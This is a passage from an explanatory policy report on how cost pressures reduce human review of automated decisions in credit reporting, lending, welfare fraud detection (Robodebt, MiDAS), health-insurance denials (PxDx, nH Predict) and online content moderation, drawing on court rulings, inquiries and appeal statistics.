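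Most people never dispute anything on their credit reports. *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports* (Sandler, 2021) examined accounts opened between 2012 and 2019 in a CFPB sample of about five million credit records. Lenders had flagged 0.75 per cent of car loans as disputed at some point. The rate was 2.8 per cent in mostly Black neighbourhoods and 0.8 per cent in mostly white ones, and people who disputed accounts tended to have lower credit scores. These borrowers may face more errors, but lenders also refuse them more often, and a refusal based on a credit report comes with a notice that may lead them to check their file. The average disputed car loan had been on file for 856 days before the flag appeared, so some errors may have affected other credit decisions for two years before anyone complained.

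### How courts have read "reasonable"

Jennifer Cushman's case, the source of the six-minute figure, also produced the leading ruling on how much a bureau must spend investigating a dispute. In 1993 somebody, possibly a member of her household, took out three credit cards in her name and ran up about $2,400. When Cushman complained to TransUnion, a clerk telephoned American Express and Chase to ask whether their identifying details matched the credit report. They did, as they would if a fraudster had used her real details, so the debts stayed on her file. Cushman wrote again and offered sworn statements, and TransUnion repeated the check. After she contacted the lenders herself, a Citibank employee compared her handwriting with the card application and concluded that it was fraudulent.

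TransUnion argued that it only had to confirm the entry with the lender. The Third Circuit held that a reinvestigation must be more than "merely parroting" what others had reported. Whether the bureau must look further depends partly on how the cost of checking compares with the possible harm to the consumer. The judges accepted that it might cost too much to verify every entry before anyone complained. But once a consumer disputes an entry, the bureau has to check only that one and has a reason to think it may be wrong. A jury could therefore find that 75 cents was too little to spend on a reinvestigation.

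This is a cost test much like Learned Hand's, but unlike Colorado's, it lets a jury do the weighing. Consumers can sue under the FCRA for damages and legal fees, so a bureau's own view of what is reasonable is not final.

The Fourth Circuit applied the same test to lenders in Linda Johnson's case. MBNA argued that the act required only a brief look at its records. The judges replied that an investigation means a careful inquiry, and upheld a jury's award of $90,300. MBNA also argued that a better search would have changed nothing because it had discarded the original application after five years. The judges answered that MBNA could then have told the bureaus it could not verify that she was responsible for the debt, and the bureaus would have had to delete or modify the entry.

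Recent rulings depend less on cost and more on the kind of question in dispute. According to Sarvadi (2026), in *Reasonable Reinvestigation, Not Legal Adjudication*, many federal courts now agree that a bureau or lender is liable only for missing an error that is "objectively and readily verifiable". An error in the amount owed or the date of a payment usually qualifies, but a dispute that requires judging who is telling the truth or settling an open legal question usually does not. A good argument for this limit is that credit bureaus cannot compel witnesses to testify and so are poorly suited to deciding such disputes.

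Furnishers may still have to investigate a dispute that raises a legal question. In *Roberts v. Carter-Young* (2025), a consumer said that a debt was fabricated, and the trial judge dismissed her case because she had raised a legal dispute. The Fourth Circuit revived it because the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not exclude legal disputes as such, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fourth Circuit Issues Ruling on Furnishers Duty to Investigate Legal Disputes* (2025).

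The newer approach hurts consumers most in identity theft disputes. In the Second Circuit's *Suluki v. Credit One Bank, NA* (2025), a woman said her mother had opened a card in her name. The bank won without a trial because the judges found that no reasonable investigation would have led to a different result. Orrick's *Court rules in favor of furnisher in FCRA identity theft dispute* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge in New York also ruled for a lender without a trial, against a man who had sent an identity theft report and identification documents about a car loan.

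The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, seems to have changed its position the most. In 1993 it held that a bureau could not leave it to lenders to decide whether a consumer's son had opened accounts in the consumer's name. In *Reyes v. Equifax* (2025) it held that Equifax had acted reasonably when it asked Citibank about an account that Reyes attributed to identity theft, and Citibank confirmed that the account was hers. *Sworn Truth, Ignored* (Rubinov, 2025), written for a law firm that represents consumers, argues that the court misread the act. The judges treated Reyes's dispute as a legal question, so the two rulings may not strictly conflict. But TransUnion could have used the same reasoning to defend its two telephone calls in Cushman's case, where the answer turned out to depend on a signature.

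The e-OSCAR codes also matter more after *Johnson v. Freedom Mortgage* (2026), in which the Eighth Circuit held that a lender's duty depends on the information in the dispute form it receives, so a vague description may justify a more limited investigation. That is fair to the lender, which cannot look into a complaint it never received. But the consumer may have written a detailed letter that the bureau reduced to a code. The bureau and the lender can then each claim to have acted reasonably on the information they had, although nobody compared the consumer's evidence with the disputed record. The consumer could still sue the bureau for failing to forward relevant information.

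The CFPB has also challenged the bureaus' reliance on lenders. It sued Experian in January 2025, alleging that the company routinely only forwarded disputes and applied the lenders' answers, even when it had evidence that a lender was unreliable. The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in early 2026, according to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*.

### Who looks at a refused application?

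Another law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers the refusal itself. It requires the lender to give a refused applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The CFPB told lenders in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not exempt them from this duty. Neither this act nor the FCRA entitles her to have a person reconsider the decision, though some lenders offer this voluntarily. Colorado will be an exception from January 2027, and banks there will also have to comply because the legislature dropped their exemption, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes.

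Lenders that automate credit decisions commonly sort applications into three queues. In *Automated Loan Decisioning*, a blog post by the software vendor dotData, the software approves "green" applications, rejects "red" ones that break a fixed rule, and sends "yellow" ones to a person. The post estimates that an underwriter handles 80 to 120 applications a month, at a cost of $40 to $70 per car loan. Lenders pay for this review when a person's judgment might turn an uncertain case into a profitable loan.

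Underwriters therefore focus on borderline cases, while a bad record can send an application straight to the red queue. If the software has a rule against unpaid debts, and the woman's repaid debt still appears as unpaid, it will reject her without involving an underwriter. Similarly, British recruiters barely looked at low-scoring candidates.

There is no reliable national figure for the share of applications that lenders still refer to a person. Khoei found in *When Models Fail* that the use of automated underwriting for car loans varies greatly between lenders and even within them, and that some still rely mainly on people. By contrast, the online lending platform Upstart reported in 2025 that more than 90 per cent of its loans were fully automated. That figure covers only loans it made, so it does not show how many refused applicants had a person look at their case.

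### Europe's new right for borrowers

EU consumer credit law now goes further than American law. Directive 2023/2225, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention when the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing. A borrower can get a clear explanation of the assessment, express her view, and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her credit must tell her about this right.

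The directive deals with two weaknesses of Article 22. Its right to human intervention does not depend on a decision being solely automated, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the software's output. Borrowers can also exercise the right against the lender, which can grant the loan, whereas after *SCHUFA* they might have had to turn to a credit bureau. The directive requires the information used in an assessment to be proportionate to the nature, value and risks of the loan, but it sets no such limit on human intervention, so a lender owes the review even for a small loan on which it would lose money. The directive has applied for about two weeks, so there is no evidence yet of how thorough the reviews are.

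In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 under the GDPR. The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit standing, and the fine was for failing to give them an adequate explanation when they asked. The case shows that a regulator will enforce the duty to explain, but it does not show how regulators would judge a hurried human review.

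### What people add to lending decisions

The best experimental evidence favours algorithms. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied a randomised experiment in American car lending in which either a person or an algorithm handled each application. Loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2 per cent more profit and defaulted 6.8 per cent less often than those underwritten by people. An earlier version of the paper (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) reported a sample of 140,000 applications.

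People did about as well as software on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on riskier and more complex ones, which is a problem for lenders that send their difficult cases to underwriters. Incentives may be part of the reason. Indarte (2021) said in a discussion of the paper that people fell further behind where there was most to gain from strategic manipulation.

This is a strong reason not to require a human underwriter for every loan, but it is weaker evidence against review on request. The experiment compared a person's decision with an algorithm's, and did not measure what happens when a person re-examines a refusal with new evidence from the applicant. Defaults and profits are visible only for loans that the lender made, so neither figure includes people who were wrongly refused. Part of the extra profit came at the borrowers' expense, through higher interest rates.

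Costello, Down and Mehta reached a more favourable view of human judgment in *Machine + Man* (2020). In a randomised trial with firms that extend credit to other businesses, they gave some lenders a slider to adjust the output of a machine's credit model, and found that this discretion could improve on the machine's recommendations. The two studies are compatible, because a supplier may know things about a regular customer that the model does not, whereas a car lender's underwriter mostly reads the same file as the software. By that reasoning, a reviewer adds most when the applicant brings information the software never had, such as proof that she repaid a debt. But the trial involved business credit and lenders with their own money at stake, so it does not show how well a bank's complaints staff would do.

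Another reason to keep human underwriters is that a model can fail when conditions change. Khoei compares automated and manual car lending around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, a shock absent from the models' training data, and argues that some lenders retain underwriters as a safeguard against such failures. If so, a lender that measures underwriters' value only in normal years will underestimate it, much as Gan and Gan's model would predict.

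### A low level from the start, with some decline

Human review of credit disputes has been limited for as long as anyone has measured it. In the 1990s, TransUnion's clerks checked that names and addresses matched. MBNA's staff did the same a few years later, and Equifax was still deferring to lenders in the 2020s. Review may have been better before the 1990s. In the early 1970s the United States had more than 2,250 credit bureaus, most of them local, and some may have known their customers well enough to investigate properly, but there are no figures on how they handled disputes.

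The human effort spent on each dispute has probably fallen since the 1990s, from six minutes at one bureau to almost nothing in most disputes at another. Consumers lost less than the fall in labour suggests, because a computer can match an address as well as a clerk on the telephone can. Underwriting changed more, and software now makes many decisions that people once made. American law never required a person to make those decisions, so lenders needed no escape clause.

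Cost explains this history better than the wording of the FCRA. The act does not let a bureau refuse a dispute because it is expensive, and judges at first used "reasonable" to demand more than the bureaus wanted to do. The bureaus accepted millions of disputes and made each one cheap to process. The wording mattered when somebody sued, as in Johnson's case, which led to a $90,300 award. The 2025 ruling in *Reyes* suggests that courts can also lower the standard without Congress amending the act.

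## What happened when benefits agencies and insurers cut human review to save money?

American benefits agencies must give recipients something close to a human decision, although American lenders don't have to give one to applicants they refuse. The Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process, and in 1970 the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that due process requires a hearing before a state stops someone's welfare payments. Justice Lewis Powell's opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made the government's costs part of the test for when it must hold such a hearing.

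### A hearing before or after the payments stop

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire about his health. After reading it and reports from two doctors, a state agency told him it thought he could work again. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine and that the agency already had enough evidence to prove his disability. The agency stopped his benefits anyway. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before his benefits stopped.

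Powell's opinion for the majority weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguards would require

These are roughly the harm, the chance of a corrected error, and the cost in the formula for a cost test.

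On the first factor, Eldridge would get full back pay if he won, so he stood to lose only his income during the wait, which usually lasted more than a year. Powell accepted that this could be a serious hardship, but less serious than for people on welfare, because disability benefits do not depend on need. On the second, doctors' written reports decide most disability cases, so he expected a hearing in person to add little. On the third, almost everyone would ask for a hearing if benefits continued until then, and the government would pay many people who were not entitled. Ruling against Eldridge, Powell wrote that cost alone could not settle the question, but that the money for this might "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

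Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6 per cent of appeals after an unsuccessful reconsideration succeeded. Powell preferred to count reversals as a share of all denials, which gave 12.2 per cent, or 3.3 per cent excluding the errors that the agency corrected on reconsideration. His method assumes that everyone who did not appeal was correctly refused, which is no safer than assuming that they would have won as often as those who appealed.

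Justice William Brennan noted in his dissent that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, a lender foreclosed on his home and the family had to sleep in one bed (US Supreme Court). In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw criticised the test for treating due process as a question of technique instead of asking which values it protects. In *A Re-Evaluation of Mathews v. Eldridge in Light of Administrative Shortcomings*, Kubitschek accepted the test but argued that the Court had relied on false assumptions, including that the agency would apply the law in good faith.

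The reply to Mashaw is that somebody has to decide how much procedure a limited budget will buy, and it is better for judges to decide openly than for an agency to decide quietly. The test can also require more procedure when the facts change. *Adaptable Due Process* argues that automated benefit cut-offs, which recipients find hard to challenge, may be such a change.

Congress eventually gave people like Eldridge most of what he had wanted. A law passed in January 1983 let them keep their benefits until a judge had heard their case. Congress made this temporary provision permanent in 1990, according to the Social Security Administration.

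### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme cut human checking without any test of this kind. The Department of Human Services proposed the scheme, and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It was meant to recover overpayments from welfare recipients going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The 2015 budget forecast that the package containing the scheme would save A$1.7 billion over five years.

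Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly totals. The department had compared the two for years, but its staff investigated only about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to recipients asking them to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply or could not produce records, the software divided their yearly income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

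Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and receives A$550 a fortnight in benefits in the second half. She correctly reports that she earned nothing in those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her wages over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. If earning A$1,000 a fortnight would have cut her benefit to A$100, the software calculates a debt of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

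An officer who looked at her payslips would have seen the mistake. Instead, she had to find payslips that might be five years old and prove she did not owe the money, although the law required the government to establish the debt. The department saved money on the investigation partly by making recipients do the work, much as credit bureaus shifted work to lenders by reducing letters to codes.

People who appealed sometimes won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued until 2019 despite numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, and the department did not appeal to a level where the ruling would have been public. Each successful appeal therefore corrected one debt, but the department did not use the decision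 to correct others.

In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. That month the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful. The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and the minister for government services put the number of victims at 433,000 (The New Daily, 2023). A 2020 class action settlement, which the government valued at A$1.2 billion, consisted mostly of refunds and cancelled debts and included A$112 million in compensation.

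In July 2023, the Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words repeated in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The preface to the Commission's report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how far public servants went to help ministers "on a quest for savings". It also describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. By the Commission's count, successive budgets had forecast about A$4.8 billion in savings, but the government saved about A$406 million and spent A$971 million running the scheme and winding it up.

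The government accepted nearly all of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and in late 2024 it consulted on a legal framework for automated government decisions. In September 2025 it agreed to pay Robodebt's victims a further A$475 million. From 10 December 2026, a separate amendment to Australia's privacy law requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use software to make significant decisions. Such disclosure would have helped Robodebt's victims only a little, because they knew they had received a debt notice but didn't know how to disprove it.

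### Michigan's computer-only fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor found that it may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency bought software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which began deciding fraud cases by itself in October 2013 and also searched claims going back six years (InsuranceNewsNet, *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*).

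When an employer's records disagreed with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could treat that as grounds for finding fraud, even if the questionnaire had gone to an online account the claimant no longer used. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, and the state collected it by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds. Some errors resembled Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that some people had not earned the money in the weeks when they claimed benefits.

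Michigan later re-examined the fraud findings it had made from October 2013 to August 2015. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results for people who had not appealed.

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Findings of fraud reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
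| Both groups together | 62,784 | about 70% |

Many accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93 per cent. That figure comes from an earlier batch, in which the state found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The 85 per cent figure covers more cases and is the better estimate for findings by software alone. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. MiDAS was therefore better at finding overpayments than the reversal rate suggests, but very bad at judging intent, which is the part of a fraud case that most needs a person.

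Fraud findings that involved an investigator were reversed about half as often as those that didn't. Some of that difference may be due to the cases themselves, because the agency did not choose at random which ones to refer. A reversal rate of 44 per cent is still terrible for findings of fraud. Automation bias may have affected the investigators, since they started from an accusation the software had already made, but poor training or a strict policy could have produced the same figure.

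Human review would have been worth its cost on almost any assumptions. The agency refunded more than $20.8 million, or about $470 for each reversed finding. At an 85% error rate, a reviewer who caught half of the software's errors would have saved an average of about $200 in refunds per review (0.85 × 0.5 × $470). This figure excludes the harm to people who lost homes and cars or went bankrupt. A cost test that used an accurate error rate would have required the agency to keep its reviewers.

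The agency changed its practice in 2015. In December 2016, Michigan's legislature prohibited findings of fraud based solely on a mismatch a computer had identified. Before the agency can find fraud, an employee must now examine the facts and independently decide that the person broke the rules on purpose. The legislature put no cost limit on this duty.

Compensation took much longer. In 2017 the agency settled one lawsuit and agreed, among other things, to keep delaying collection while a person's appeal was pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017)). In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that it did not owe damages in *Bauserman*, a class action that began in 2015 (Michigan Public (2022)). A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024. By then the state had acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions,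 according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. The settlement covers about 3,000 people, a small fraction of those MiDAS wrongly accused, partly because many had lost money too early to qualify.

### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2-second review

Private insurers have a more direct interest in refusing claims than a public agency does. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx at the American health insurer Cigna. The software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. If it isn't, the software marks the claim for denial, and a company doctor signs the denials in batches. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about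 100 hours of work, compared with 50,000 hours if they had spent ten minutes on each file.

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds, but an insurer can pay a claim without review. Former executives said that a proper denial could cost a few hundred dollars, since a nurse screened the claim and a doctor then examined it. Cigna therefore found it cheaper to pay small claims. As long as the review was real, its cost protected patients by making small claims unprofitable to deny.

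PxDx removed that protection. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that the change would deny 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, and it went on to add the test. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna expected to save by denying them.

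Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims the company had a right to refuse, and said everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unnecessary care. His argument has some merit where the rule is definite. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who opens the file will usually reach the same answer, as with a credit card applicant whose score is below a fixed threshold. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them.

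But checking a claim against the list leaves out any facts not in the codes. Nick van Terheyden's doctor ordered a $350 blood test because he suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. Cigna denied the claim. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would normally require a test. An independent doctor reversed the decision seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

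Patients who sued Cigna have had difficulty proving that its PxDx system handled their claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) removed three of the six plaintiffs from the claims about PxDx. Cigna's medical officer had stated that PxDx denials come with a particular letter and that these three had not received one, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. The judge let others pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members, because their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary (Courthouse News). In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

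### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, involves sicker patients and much larger bills. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, and about half of its members are covered by private insurers through Medicare Advantage. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, used software called nH Predict to help manage patients' care in nursing facilities after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth ended coverage based on the software's output instead of doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth says nH Predict does not make coverage decisions.

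According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the remaining legal claims depend on whether UnitedHealth did what it told its customers it would do, which was to have "clinical services staff" and "physicians" decide claims. The judge also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests a link, but UnitedHealth may have changed its policies and staff at the same time, and a higher denial rate does not show that the additional denials were wrong.

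The March 2026 order should produce better evidence, because it requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents from 2017 onwards about how it handled these claims, what savings it expected from naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadlines for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. In August, the parties were still arguing about whether members could recover part of their premiums, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). No court has yet decided how much human review the patients received.

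In their complaint, the plaintiffs allege that more than 90 per cent of the denials that patients appeal are reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. If both figures are right, the known reversals amount to less than 0.2 per cent of all denials, and the error rate among the rest is unknown. News reports nevertheless often presented the first figure as a 90 per cent error rate for nH Predict.

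### What appeals can and cannot reveal

Better data are available for Medicare Advantage because insurers must report them to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analyses the reports each year. In 2024, insurers decided about 53 million requests for prior authorisation, which is approval before treatment, and denied 4.1 million of them in whole or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials. Insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials.

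Out of every 100 denials, then, about 12 led to an appeal and more than 9 to a reversal. This suggests that many people who would win never appeal. If everyone with a good case were already appealing, additional appeals would mostly fail. Between 2022 and 2023, the appeal rate rose from 9.9 to 11.7 per cent, while the reversal rate fell only from 83.2 to 81.7 per cent. If the denials were similar in both years, about 73 per cent of the extra appeals succeeded. An insurer also has little financial reason to avoid wrong denials when nearly nine in ten of all denials go unchallenged.

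But the reversal rate is not the error rate of all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, as are people whose doctors have time to help. Some reversals also follow new documents, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence the insurer had at the time. Based on the appeal figures alone, the share of wrong denials in 2024 could be anywhere from about 9 per cent, if every unappealed denial was correct, to about 98 per cent, if every one was wrong.

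Measuring how often insurers wrongly refuse care requires a review that includes cases nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US health department reviewed a random sample of Medicare Advantage denials from June 2019 and found that 13 per cent of the refused prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the 80 per cent of appealed denials that were overturned, and it supports insurers' argument that most denials are correct. But if the same rate applied in 2024, insurers wrongly refused more than 500,000 requests that year.

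In Michigan, by contrast, claimants had appealed only about 7 per cent of the fraud findings from the MiDAS period, and when the state examined the rest, it reversed 70 per cent. A manager who saw only the low appeal rate could not have known whether most of the findings were right.

### Did a cost rule permit these cuts?

Only in Eldridge's case did a legal cost test justify giving people less human review.

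| Case | What the organisation owed | Did cost limit the duty? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldridge | A hearing, at a time that depends on the three factors | Yes, and judges did the weighing | The hearing came after the cut-off until Congress intervened |
| Robodebt | Proof that the person owed the debt | No | The department stopped checking, and the scheme was unlawful |
| MiDAS | Due process before the state took money | Only through the *Mathews* test, which the agency did not use to justify the system | Software made findings alone, and the state later paid damages |
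| Cigna's PxDx | A doctor's review, under many state laws and the plans' own terms | No | Doctors signed in bulk, and the litigation continues |
| nH Predict | Decisions by clinical staff and physicians, under the plans' own terms | No | The parties dispute whether clinicians decided |

Four of the five examples therefore support the view that cost can reduce human review even without an escape clause. In Robodebt and MiDAS, governments short of money stopped paying people to check cases. Cigna still had doctors sign decisions but removed nearly all of the work behind the signature, as would be expected if cost drives the cuts and a rule prevents companies from openly refusing human review.

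However, the comparison is biased towards scandals, because those are what journalists and royal commissions investigate. An organisation that lawfully declines to review cases under a cost clause is less likely to cause a scandal, and many reductions of this kind could have gone uninvestigated.

Eldridge's case also suggests that an explicit cost test has the advantage of being open to challenge. The Court published its reasons and figures, critics could dispute them, and Congress changed the result within seven years. Robodebt's victims waited about as long for a full account, and got it only because a new government set up a Royal Commission. Colorado's clause would share this advantage only if companies had to disclose their refusals of human review.

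### Laws that put a clinician back

Several states have responded by requiring clinicians to make or review medical denials, with no exception for cost. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may make those decisions. Texas and Maryland passed similar limits in 2025, and since January 2026 Nebraska has barred insurers from basing such a denial solely on AI. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

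Arizona's wording is the most useful of these against a system like PxDx. California already required a licensed physician to make medical denials before 2025, and the patients suing Cigna rely on that older rule. But a law that specifies only who decides leaves room to argue that a physician's signature is enough, even if the physician signs fifty denials in ten seconds. None of these states sets a minimum time per case, though, and a regulator would probably need an insurer's internal timing records, like those ProPublica obtained, to tell whether its doctors had read the files.

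If insurers obey the state laws, they will probably approve more small claims, because a proper review would cost more than the denial saves. Patients would benefit directly, but premiums would have to cover some unnecessary tests. The laws also have a large gap, because federal law generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and these plans cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs.

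In January 2026, CMS began a six-year pilot of AI review in the part of Medicare that the government runs directly, which has traditionally required prior authorisation for very few services. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help assess requests for a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and certain nerve stimulators. The software may support an approval, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like.

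CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for the quality of their work. If a company keeps 10 per cent and refuses a $10,000 procedure, it earns $1,000, easily enough to pay a clinician for several hours of careful review. But it earns that money only if the clinician refuses the procedure. The danger is that the company will encourage reviewers to refuse requests the software flags, and a cost clause would be irrelevant to that problem. CMS could detect such pressure by auditing a random sample of refusals.

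## How much human review is left in content moderation?

Online platforms remove most rule-breaking posts without human review, whereas a clinician must make every refusal in Medicare's AI pilot. *TikTok continues to add users in EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that software alone handled 94.1 per cent of TikTok's EU removals in the first half of 2026. Platforms make far more decisions than lenders or benefits agencies do, and a wrong one usually harms the person less, although losing an account can mean losing an income. The case for limiting human review because of its cost is therefore easier to make here than in credit or health care.

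### From detection to an outside appeal

Moderation usually begins with software that scans posts and estimates how likely each one is to break a rule. If the estimate is above a set level, called the confidence threshold, the software removes the post automatically. Less certain cases go into a queue for human moderators, along with posts that users have reported. A person whose post is removed can appeal to the platform and, in the EU, then take the dispute to an outside settlement body.

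In May 2023 a news outlet posted a video on Facebook of a Pakistani politician who called in parliament for the hanging of public officials, including himself. Facebook's software flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement. Two human reviewers disagreed about whether it broke the rules. Policy experts at Meta, Facebook's owner, then cleared it, and Meta's Oversight Board agreed with them. Few posts get this much attention, and the two reviewers' disagreement suggests that the outcome for an ordinary post can depend on which reviewer sees it.

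In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, said automation lets a single reviewer's decision cover many more pieces of content. Some removals that platforms count as automated may therefore repeat a person's earlier judgment. Rosen said Facebook also used software to rank the review queue, so that reviewers saw the most harmful and most widely viewed posts first.

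### Moving the threshold

Suppose a platform's software flags 100,000 posts a day and scores each one out of 100.

| Software's score | Posts a day | Posts that break no rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95 or more | 40,000 | 800 (2%) |
| 80 to 94 | 30,000 | 3,000 (10%) |
| Below 80 | 30,000 | 15,000 (50%) |

With the threshold at 95, the software removes 40,000 posts, 800 of them wrongly, and people review the other 60,000. At one minute per post, the review takes 1,000 hours a day. Lowering the threshold to 80 cuts the review time to 500 hours, but the software then removes 3,800 harmless posts.

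Total wrongful removals grow less sharply, because human reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly remove one in ten of the harmless posts they see, the total roughly doubles, from 2,600 to 5,300 a day.

The platform could instead halve its staff and keep the threshold at 95. Reviewers would then get through only half the queue, and even if they took the higher-scoring half, 15,000 rule-breaking posts would stay up each day. The staff cuts would hurt people affected by those posts, rather than people whose harmless posts a lower threshold would remove. A platform can do either without an escape clause.

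### When the moderators went home

In March 2020, the large platforms sent their moderators home because of the COVID-19 pandemic and lost much of their human review within weeks. Moderation software has improved a great deal since then, but the episode is still a rare natural experiment.

YouTube normally has people check videos that its software flags, and each quarter they find that millions of them break no rule. In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube said it could either remove only as many videos as its remaining reviewers could handle, which would leave more harmful ones up, or let software remove more videos that nobody had checked, and it chose the second option. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

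The table combines figures from Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020), Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020), Search Engine Journal and YouTube's post. The last row covers a later quarter and comes from Google's *Transparency Report*. The appeal totals for 2020 are estimates based on rounded figures.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
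|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 22% |
| January to March 2020 | 6.1 million | about 160,000 | 25% |
| April to June 2020 | 11.4 million | about 320,000 | 50% |
| A later quarter | 9.1 million | 369,398 | 13% |

Appeals and the reversal rate both doubled in the spring of 2020. If the additional appeals had come mainly from people with weak cases, the reversal rate would have fallen, so YouTube was almost certainly removing more harmless videos than before. Appeals rose even though YouTube had stopped issuing strikes, its penalties against channels, for most videos that it removed without human review, which gave video owners less reason to appeal.

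The figures can't show how many removals were wrong, because owners appealed fewer than 3 per cent of them. They also don't isolate the effect of losing reviewers, because YouTube deliberately accepted more mistakes at the same time. The 2019 figures are slightly doubtful too, because in June 2020 Google changed how it counts appeals, according to its *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

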